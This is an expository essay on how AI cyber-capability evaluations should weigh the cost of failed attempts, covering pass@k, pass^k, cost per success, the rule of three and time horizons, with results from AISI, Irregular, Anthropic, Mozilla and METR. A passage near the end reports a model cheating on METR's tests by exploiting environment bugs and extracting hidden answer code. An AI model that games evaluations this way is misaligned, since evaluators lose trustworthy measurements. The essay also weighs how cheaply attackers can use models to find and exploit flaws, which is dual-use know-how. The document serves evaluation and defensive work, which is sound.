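# Sorting AI threat models by what a failed attempt costs

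## What counts as an attempt and what a failure costs

AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. They give a model a harmful task in a closed environment, run it several times and report how often it succeeds. This success rate is an incomplete measure of danger because it leaves out what a failed attempt would cost someone who meant to do harm.

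Suppose a model succeeds at some task in 2% of tries. In one scenario, the task is to find an exploitable flaw in a program that the attacker has downloaded. The attacker runs the model on a private copy, so nobody else sees the failures, and each one uses only computing time. The chance of at least one success is about 64% after 50 tries and about 95% after 150. In another scenario, the task is to break unnoticed into one particular company's network, which is monitored by a security team. If the first failure alerts the team and they shut the attacker out, the attacker gets no more tries and the chance of success stays at 2%.

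In security, a threat model is a description of who might cause harm, by what route, with what resources and against what defences. The downloaded program and the guarded network belong to different threat models, and a 2% success rate means little unless the reader knows which one applies.

### From a threat model to an attempt

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), a company that tests AI models for cyber risk, describes how to get from a threat model to such a test. The tester starts with the decision the result should inform, writes down the threat model and a concrete scenario under it, identifies the ability that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and sets the level at which that ability becomes dangerous.

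Their running example is a software developer employed at a piece of critical infrastructure who attacks it from inside. The ability they pick is moving from machine to machine within the network. One threshold they suggest requires that standard security products very probably miss the intrusion, because code that basic defences catch would do little damage in a monitored network. The definition of success therefore includes staying unnoticed before anyone has run the model.

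An attempt is one complete run at a task, from the start until success, failure or a set limit. It is also called a "run" or, in Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a "trial". The tester chooses the limit, which affects the score. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, AISI allowed each run 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, one challenge has a cut-off of 100 steps and another a cut-off of 1,000. A model that needed 1,001 steps for the second would count as having failed, and Irregular objects that a score under a fixed limit reflects an arbitrary boundary as well as the model's ability.

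Broken runs raise a similar problem. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for attack and defence exercises) that imitates a company with strong security. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with the other cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6 Astra's score is 100% if the broken run is left out and 92% if it counts as a failure.

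The test conditions matter more than that one run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that a router error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team was responding. Zero Energy therefore resembles the guarded network above without its guards, so a failed attempt there would have wasted computing time and little else. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

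### Why identical runs end differently

Testers need many attempts because the same model, given the same task, can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, so two runs from the same starting text can diverge at any token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the runs should match.

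In practice, identical requests often don't produce identical outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the mismatch to the way servers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The server's load therefore shifts the computed probabilities slightly, and sometimes a different token becomes the most probable.

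An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. Small differences between runs grow because each step builds on the ones before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of several agents on 500 software-repair tasks. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed quite different strategies. An agent's best and worst scores on the full set of tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the gap.

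One attempt therefore cannot settle whether a model "can" do a task. The usual measure is the per-attempt success rate, p, which is the share of attempts at one task that succeed. It estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed if the set-up stays the same. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate depends on the model, the method of drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. A change in any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

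### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two formulas turn p into a statement about several attempts. Best-of-k, which researchers write as pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and what remains is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

All-attempts-succeed, which researchers write as pass^k, is the chance that every one of the k attempts succeeds:

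pass^k = p^k.

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent of one another, which real attempts need not be.

A model with p = 0.1 has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (best-of-ten), but only a one in ten billion chance of succeeding every time. With p = 0.9, best-of-ten is practically 100%, but the chance of ten successes in a row is only 35%. Over ten attempts, a model that most people would call bad at the task will probably succeed at least once, and one they would call good at it will probably fail at least once.

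Both measures come from work on ordinary software that didn't consider attackers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularized pass@k, which it credits to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. It tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 small programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

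Counting that way made sense because each problem came with automatic tests, which could identify a working program among the hundred. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when the researchers used the tests to choose among the 100 samples, but 44.5% when they instead took the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. Best-of-k therefore assumes an easy way to recognise a success. An attacker with a downloaded program generally has one, because they can try each candidate attack on their private copy. Someone who asks a model for a long plan that nobody can check until the end is in a worse position.

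*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for the opposite situation. It simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, where a company wants every customer who makes the same request to get the right result. GPT-4o, then among the best models available, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts (pass^8) was only about 25%. The measure is still in use, though the models tested then are long out of date.

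In its guide, Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents where consistency is essential. Applying this product advice to threat models requires asking whether the attacker can discard failures, like the programmer who throws away ninety-nine bad samples, or must answer for each one, like the shop.

A best-of-k figure needs to be reported with its k, and developers use different values. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits the test outcomes that developers report. Anthropic scored a set of challenges on 30 attempts each, while in a report on Google's Gemini models, a challenge counted as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. A task with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 23% chance of counting as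 solved at five attempts and a 79% chance at thirty.

The formulas also don't work on an average over different tasks. One agent in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. With that rate and k = 5, the formulas predict that it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so retries helped less and consistent success was more common than the average suggested. Chen and colleagues show the same spread in one model, whose chances of success per sample on three example problems were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The relevant rate for a threat model is the one for the particular task the attacker needs.

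### What a row of failures rules out

Even when evaluators see no successes, as they often do, the true success rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. If 520 harmful requests draw no harmful answers, the upper limit is still 0.57%. An upper limit of 1% requires 299 attempts without a success.

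The model from the opening scenarios, which has a 2% success rate, would fail all 50 attempts in about 36% of such tests. After 50 straight failures, the rule still allows a true rate of up to 6%. Ruling out 2% takes about 150 failures in a row. Whether the rate is 2% or zero determines whether an attacker with a private copy and a small budget can succeed by retrying.

The same rule puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate when every run succeeds. Twelve successes in twelve runs, the Zero Energy result for GPT-6.2 Astra, are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. The 3/n approximation gives 25%, but the exact calculation is better with so few runs. An attacker who gets only one chance could therefore still face a substantial risk of failure.

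The arithmetic does not show whether the test itself is faulty. Anthropic warns that when an advanced model fails all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

In a long task, a failure may or may not erase the progress made so far. Suppose an intrusion has four steps, each of which works one time in ten. If any failure sends the attacker back to the start, one run in 10,000 gets through all four steps. If the attacker keeps the steps already completed, the intrusion takes forty tries on average, ten for each step.

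In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this matters when an agent fails every trial. In their example, the agent starts ten times at each of four steps and fails all forty times. An evaluator could then be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% within 169 tries if each failure resets the task, or within 10 tries if the attacker keeps the progress. A try here covers one step, whereas an attempt elsewhere is a complete run. Both figures assume that no step is easier in the field than in the laboratory, which the test cannot check.

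### Four costs of a failed attempt

Every failed attempt uses money and time. On one of Irregular's challenges, an average run cost $40.18 and a successful run only $7.15, because a successful run stops at the goal while a failing one uses all its allowed steps. When the attacker works on a private copy, they usually lose nothing else.

A failure can also raise an alert. An intruder tries a wrong password on a company's server, the server logs it, and a member of the security team investigates. The intruder can still try again, but the team is now watching and may tighten its defences.

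Losing access is a harsher consequence. An intruder may be using an employee's stolen password when a clumsy attempt reveals the theft and the company changes the password. More computing time will not restore that access. Irregular says that in operations against a specific live system, a failed attempt can permanently close the path the attacker was using.

Some failures do irreversible harm, often to someone other than the person making the attempt. In the online shop simulated by Yao and colleagues, a customer can change a pending order only once. If an agent makes the wrong change, even a perfect second attempt does not help, and the customer bears the loss. In a shop the loss is small, but an AI system in charge of dangerous equipment could do the same kind of harm on a far larger scale.

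Each of the four views of how to measure risk gives most weight to a different part of this list:

- One success is enough: if failures cost only money, an evaluator should look at best-of-k or at the expected cost per success, which is the total spending divided by the number of successes.
- Only dependable success counts: if a single failure ends the campaign (all the attempts that one actor makes toward one goal), a model is dangerous only once it succeeds nearly every time.
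- The rare failure is itself the harm: for a system that people rely on, what matters is how often it fails across all the occasions on which it could.
- The price of each failure should be modelled: an evaluator should estimate the costs, including the chance that one failed attempt gives the attacker away, and calculate the risk from them.

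## The view that one success is enough

If an attacker loses only computing time when an attempt fails, a low success rate mostly indicates how much one success would cost. Evaluators who take this view estimate that cost and ask whether anyone dangerous could afford it.

Irregular makes the case most fully. Evaluators usually run a task a few dozen or a hundred times. A model that succeeds once in a hundred runs scores 1% and looks incompetent. But if each run costs $1, someone who keeps trying will spend $100 on average to get one success, which many criminals can afford. Irregular thinks people misread the score because they judge models like human test-takers. A person who fails the same test ninety-nine times probably lacks the skill, but a model may have the skill and show it only occasionally.

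### The price of one success

Irregular's alternative measure is the expected cost per success, which is c/p if a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p. Irregular calculated it for two of its own cybersecurity challenges, using a model that was among the best available around the end of 2025. The last column of the table adds the budget an attacker would need for a 95% chance of at least one success, calculated from the other figures.

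| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Expected cost per success | Budget for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a wrongly used encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | $667 (175 runs) |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a published flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | about $2,850 (71 runs) |

Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a low success rate still gives a manageable cost per success, as it does here. The model succeeded more than twice as often on the network task, but each success there cost over four times as much, so success rate and cost per success also rank the tasks differently.

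A successful run on the encryption task cost only $2.87, but the price of a success has to include the failed runs too, since nobody can buy only the successful ones.

The expected cost is an average over many campaigns, and a single campaign can go much worse. At a 1.7% success rate, $224 pays for about 59 runs, which leaves a 36% chance that none succeeds. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 175 runs, or about $667. For any small success rate, a 95% chance costs about three times the expected cost. A criminal group that runs hundreds of campaigns can plan with the average, but someone who needs a particular campaign to work should plan with the larger figure.

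Cost estimates based on rare successes are also unreliable. One success in 24 runs gives a rate of 4.2%, but with so little data the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 a run, the expected cost of a success would then be between about $190 and $38,000. An evaluator needs to collect several successes to estimate that cost well.

If no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated directly. Irregular interprets this result as a likely limit of the model's ability, but it wants evaluators to state how much they spent, because failing after $10,000 of attempts is very different from giving up after $2. By the rule of three, when every run fails, the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. The $10,000 test therefore suggests that a success costs at least about $3,300, while the $2 test can't rule out a cost of less than a dollar.

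### Who can afford to keep failing

Irregular considers a group with limited money and no state backing that attacks many systems and needs to break into only some of them. Expert groups with large budgets already break into chosen targets, but Irregular says people without that expertise could begin to run complex attacks at scale for $100 or $1,000 each.

Four conditions, alone or in combination, can make failures matter little to such a group. First, it may have many targets. If a method works on 1% of companies, an attacker who tries 500 of them has about a 99% chance of getting into at least one, and doesn't care which. Second, it may be able to try the same target again, since a failed cyberattack, unlike a failed physical one, can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open. Third, failure may have few consequences, because victims struggle to establish who attacked them and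 some groups don't mind public accusations. Fourth, defenders may be unable to tell real threats from failed attempts and ordinary traffic, and comprehensive monitoring can cost them more than the attack costs the attacker.

Irregular presents these as features of certain threat models and does not measure how often they hold. They clearly don't hold everywhere, and Irregular itself makes an exception for attacks on a chosen, well-guarded target, where a few failures can end the campaign.

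Where the conditions do hold, a test that allows a single attempt will understate the danger. Evaluators had made a similar point before anyone proposed pricing successes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test flaws of one common type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when they allowed several. The model is long out of date, but the gap came entirely from how people tested it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show a lower limit on what a model can do, but never an upper limit.

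Google DeepMind's safety agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends that evaluators put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, including extra computing time, but says there's no clear point at which to stop. An evaluator could put in more effort than the attacker to be safe, but the agenda says this is probably too cautious and leaves the right amount open. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of ways in which safety tests go wrong, warns that an evaluator who picks the number of attempts after seeing the results can pick one that makes the results look good. It recommends fixing the number beforehand and reporting the success rate at each stage as well as the final total.

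Reporting the cost of an attempt makes the choice of k less important. A best-of-30 score applies to an attacker who makes thirty attempts. From the cost per attempt, c, and the chance that each one succeeds, p, a reader can calculate how likely a teenager with $50 or a gang with $50,000 is to succeed at least once, provided that the attempts are independent. This fits Gekker and colleagues' advice that evaluators should match the scoring method to the decision it serves.

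### Searching for flaws on a private copy

Finding flaws in downloaded software comes closest to the ideal case, because every failure stays on the attacker's own machine and the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should leave alone. Standard checking tools catch such an error as it happens and stop the program with a report. The attacker can therefore confirm a real flaw of this kind with a repeatable crash, and discard every run that doesn't produce one.

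Anthropic has used this method on a large scale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company searched widely used programs with Mythos Preview, a model it first gave only to selected partners. The company put each program in an environment without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Each run started from a different file, which made it less likely that hundreds of runs would find the same flaw.

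A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The cost of a success also depends on what the searcher wants. It was nearly $20,000 if only the old flaw counts, but about $500 if any of forty findings would do. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that processes video, cost roughly $10,000 and also found several important flaws.

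In another test, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once at each of roughly 7,000 points where programs from about a thousand open-source projects take in data. In ten cases, the model gained full control over what the program did next. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in the same number of runs. An attacker looking for a way into any widely used program would have had ten to choose from, even though a success rate of about 0.14% would look negligible in a table of scores.

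The yield has grown quickly in the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic had scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, all of which described real bugs, though some had no bearing on security. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

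Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks the 271 flaws down into 180 high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The jump from 22 to 271 can't be credited to the models alone, because between the two campaigns Mozilla built a search system that ran many copies of a model in parallel, and its engineers spent weeks tuning it.

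Mozilla's earlier experiments show why it matters to be able to recognise a success. When Mozilla asked older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to find flaws in its code, they raised so many false alarms that the method was impractical at scale. The newer systems write and run a test for each suspected flaw and drop whatever they can't reproduce, which Mozilla calls their key feature. Without it, Mozilla could still have run the systems a thousand times at little cost, but its engineers would have had to check the resulting claims by hand.

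### Defenders get the same free retries

Software makers can run this search on their own code, and a failed run costs them as little as it costs an attacker. If each run has a 1.7% chance of finding a certain flaw, a maker who pays for 175 runs before releasing the program has a 95% chance of finding it first.

Mozilla expects this to favour defenders. Until now, it says, makers of software like Firefox accepted that they would never find every flaw and tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. An attacker could spend months looking for one flaw, while the maker had to protect the whole program. Attackers lose that advantage when flaws become cheap to find. Mozilla also argues that the number of flaws is finite, so a maker who keeps searching can eventually find them all.

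Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, though, and that takes a lot of work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the maintainers of the affected programs had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Many of those programs are open-source projects without a staff like Mozilla's. In August, Anthropic announced wider access to a successor model and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). How long defenders keep a head start depends partly on who else can get a comparable model.

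Even after a patch is released, attackers can exploit the flaw on machines that haven't installed it, and the patch shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The model picked 40 that looked usable and built working attacks from more than half of them. One of these attacks took half a day and cost under $1,000. Retries therefore help defenders most before software is released, while the code is private or few people have it, and help attackers most after a patch is released but before it is installed.

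### Objections to the price

Prices go out of date. Irregular gives the example of a task that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. A reader who relies on last year's figure will overestimate the cost of an attack. Irregular suggests repeating the tests periodically, or reporting the number of tokens used so that readers can apply current prices. The objection is fair, but it applies more strongly to the success rate, which doesn't change when a model becomes a hundred times cheaper to run.

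Attackers also differ in what they pay for a success. A skilled group that invests in good tools may pay less than the evaluator did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluator's set-up may pay far more. The gap can be wide, since in the Naptime result better tools alone took the same model from 5% to 71%. Irregular proposes a safety margin for attackers with superior methods and a threshold tied to what the relevant attackers could spend. With such a margin, a measured cost of $965 might count as $100, and the evaluator would have to defend the reduction. The assessment would still depend on judgement, but others could see that judgement and dispute it.

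The objection with the most evidence is that an attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working attack. Mozilla says that one high-severity bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser confines each website to a walled-off process called a sandbox, and an attacker generally has to combine several flaws to get out. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 several hundred times to see whether it could turn the Firefox bugs into working attacks. It succeeded twice, for about $4,000 in total, and only on a test version from which Anthropic had removed the sandbox and some other protections.

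The reply is that attackers also build the attack offline, where they can also retry without penalty, and that newer models are much better at this work. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, compared with two from Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step-change over earlier models. An attacker with such a model can do more of the work in private and approach the target with a tool that has already worked on a copy.

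Retries don't help an attack whose chance of success is close to zero. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely. Even after several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. Mozilla also saw in its logs that the model had tried many times to escape the Firefox sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign of the browser had closed.

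A finished tool must still work on the real system, where someone may be watching. Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of building the tool within budget, and the tool then has a 30% chance of working unnoticed on a guarded network that allows one try. The overall chance of success is 28.5%. Spending more on computing can raise the 95% a little, but it can't raise the overall chance above 30%.

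Finally, retrying without penalty helps little if someone can't tell which attempt worked. Memory errors show up as crashes, but some flaws are mistakes in what a program permits, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password. The program runs normally, so no tool detects the flaw, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm such findings almost perfectly, as they can with memory errors.

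The price of a success should include the cost of checking for false ones. Suppose every run on Irregular's encryption task ended with a claim of success, true or false, and an expert charged $100 to check each claim. Each run would then cost $103.81, and the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $6,100, nearly all of which would go to the expert. A second model can do some of the checking, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview vet its own bug reports before sending the most serious ones to human experts. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. An attacker without an expert would have to rely on the model's judgment, and would discover a false success only by trying it on the target.

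## The view that only dependable success counts

A tool that works on an attacker's private copy may still fail on the real system, where the owner may notice. Critics of best-of-k scores think they are misleading whenever this can happen. If the first failure ends the campaign, an attacker using a model with a 2% success rate has only a 2% chance of succeeding, and the model's best-of-50 score of 64% overstates the danger about thirtyfold.

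Irregular does not apply its method of pricing successes when an attacker needs dependable success. Its example is a skilled group, often a state or aligned with one, that attacks a particular live system and would suffer badly if caught. A failed attempt can cause legal or political trouble, alert the defenders, prompt them to strengthen the system, or permanently close that way in. Irregular concludes that a very high chance of success within a few attempts could matter more than cost.

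Irregular offers no formula for such cases but lists what an evaluator should consider: how sensitive the target is, how much exposure the attacker can tolerate, what part people play in the operation, and how many attempts the attacker can realistically make before detection. The number of attempts largely determines how good the model has to be. To have a 90% chance of getting in, an attacker needs a success rate per attempt of about 4.5% with 50 attempts, 21% with ten, 54% with three, and 90% with one. The best-of-k formula still works here if k is the number of attempts the defenders allow, which may be far smaller than the number the evaluator ran.

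Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, makes a related complaint about ordinary products in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026). He compares an agent to a twenty-sided die that passes when it lands on one particular face. The die passes 5% of the time, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%, so a tester who picks a large enough k can make almost anything look good. He says users call a tool junk if it works only once in ten tries, and they often need several steps in a row to work, so he thinks pass^k suits them much better.

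Brooker accepts pass@k when the task is simple, a reliable check can identify the successes, and no human has to deal with the failures. The search for memory errors in downloaded software meets the last two conditions, because a crash confirms the flaw and nobody has to read the failed runs. His argument therefore only slightly weakens the case for measuring the cost per success there. It is a much stronger objection to using a best-of-k score for work that a person must inspect or that a defender can see.

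### Errors across a chain of steps

Many attacks need a long series of steps, and a small chance of failure at each one adds up. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing all 32 is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72.5%, so a gain that would measure only four percentage points in a test of single steps nearly quadruples the chance of finishing. For a 90% chance, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

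In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, gives a similar explanation for the failures of earlier agents. It found that they often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

But an agent that notices a failed step can try it again, so one failure need not end the run. Suppose the agent may retry each step once, again with a 95% chance of success. It then fails both attempts at a step only 0.25% of the time, and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%.

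Agents do recover from some failures in tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most models still solved nearly as many tasks as they had without the faults. These were technical faults, such as a request that times out, which are usually easy to spot. But an agent that misreads the layout of a network may get no error message and carry on.

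A retry can also fail for the same reason as the first try. If half of the failures at each step are of this kind, one retry raises the success rate per step only to 97.5%, and the chance of completing the chain is 44% instead of 92%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. Their warning concerns systems of several agents, where copies of the same model tend to fail together, but it also applies to a chain of steps. It is safer to measure how often the agent completes the whole chain. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, equivalent to about 98.4% per step, including any recoveries.

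On a guarded network, defenders can notice a failed step even if the retry succeeds. The agent that may retry each step has a 92% chance of finishing all 32 steps, but only a 19% chance of doing so without a failure. If the defenders notice every failed step, 19% is also its chance of finishing unnoticed. If most failed steps look like ordinary errors, or nobody reads the logs, that chance could be close to 92%.

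### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

If reliability rose in step with average performance, evaluators could use one success rate for both. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether it does. They took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four dimensions with twelve measures between them:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
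- Robustness: whether it keeps working when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often it breaks the rules of its task, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

To measure the consistency of outcomes, they take the share of runs that succeed on a task, p, and calculate

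consistency = (2p − 1)²,

which they then average over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does one that it always fails. A task that it solves half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36, and nine in ten give 0.64. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent is good at anything, and a reader needs its accuracy as well. With few runs, the measure also flatters inconsistent agents. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 over five runs per task, because some of its results would look consistent by luck.

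The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant problems from GAIA, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service simulation by Yao and colleagues. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

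Accuracy rose much more than reliability over those two years. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Every model had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

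Models got better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they didn't get noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were right. This would matter to an attacker with one chance, who needs to know whether to take it. A model that is right 70% of the time is much more useful to them if it can identify beforehand the 30% it will get wrong.

The results support the view that a rising best-of-k score can hide undependable performance. They come from only two sets of tasks, neither involving an attack, with one agent setup for each. The gap must also close as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that always succeeds is consistent.

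Rabanser and colleagues think that the reliability an agent needs depends on how independently it works. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable if it works alone. The same applies to attackers, which is why Irregular includes the role of people in its list. A skilled operator who checks each proposed step can discard some of the bad ones before the target sees them. The agent can then be less dependable, but the attacker needs an expert and more time.

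### The 50% and 80% time horizons

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure that combines success rate and difficulty. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%. Both describe how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

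A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure suits work in which someone can recognise a failed run and try again, while the 80% figure suits work in which one failure in five is tolerable. Neither success rate is high enough for an attacker who must succeed the first time.

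METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR has not measured a 99% horizon. Doing so would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long humans take on them. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but their length is unknown.

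At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries mainly help with the mixed third. An attacker who can rehearse offline could also look for tasks that the model always solves and build a plan around them. But METR usually runs each task only six times, and six successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

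METR's tasks can barely measure the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for them are guesses. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

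Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success, because a lenient scorer would miss failures that a strict one would count. In its summary of a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent set-up.

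METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

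AISI uses the 80% bar for cybersecurity. Its 2026 report estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI estimates a similar doubling time at the 80% bar from METR's software results, 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

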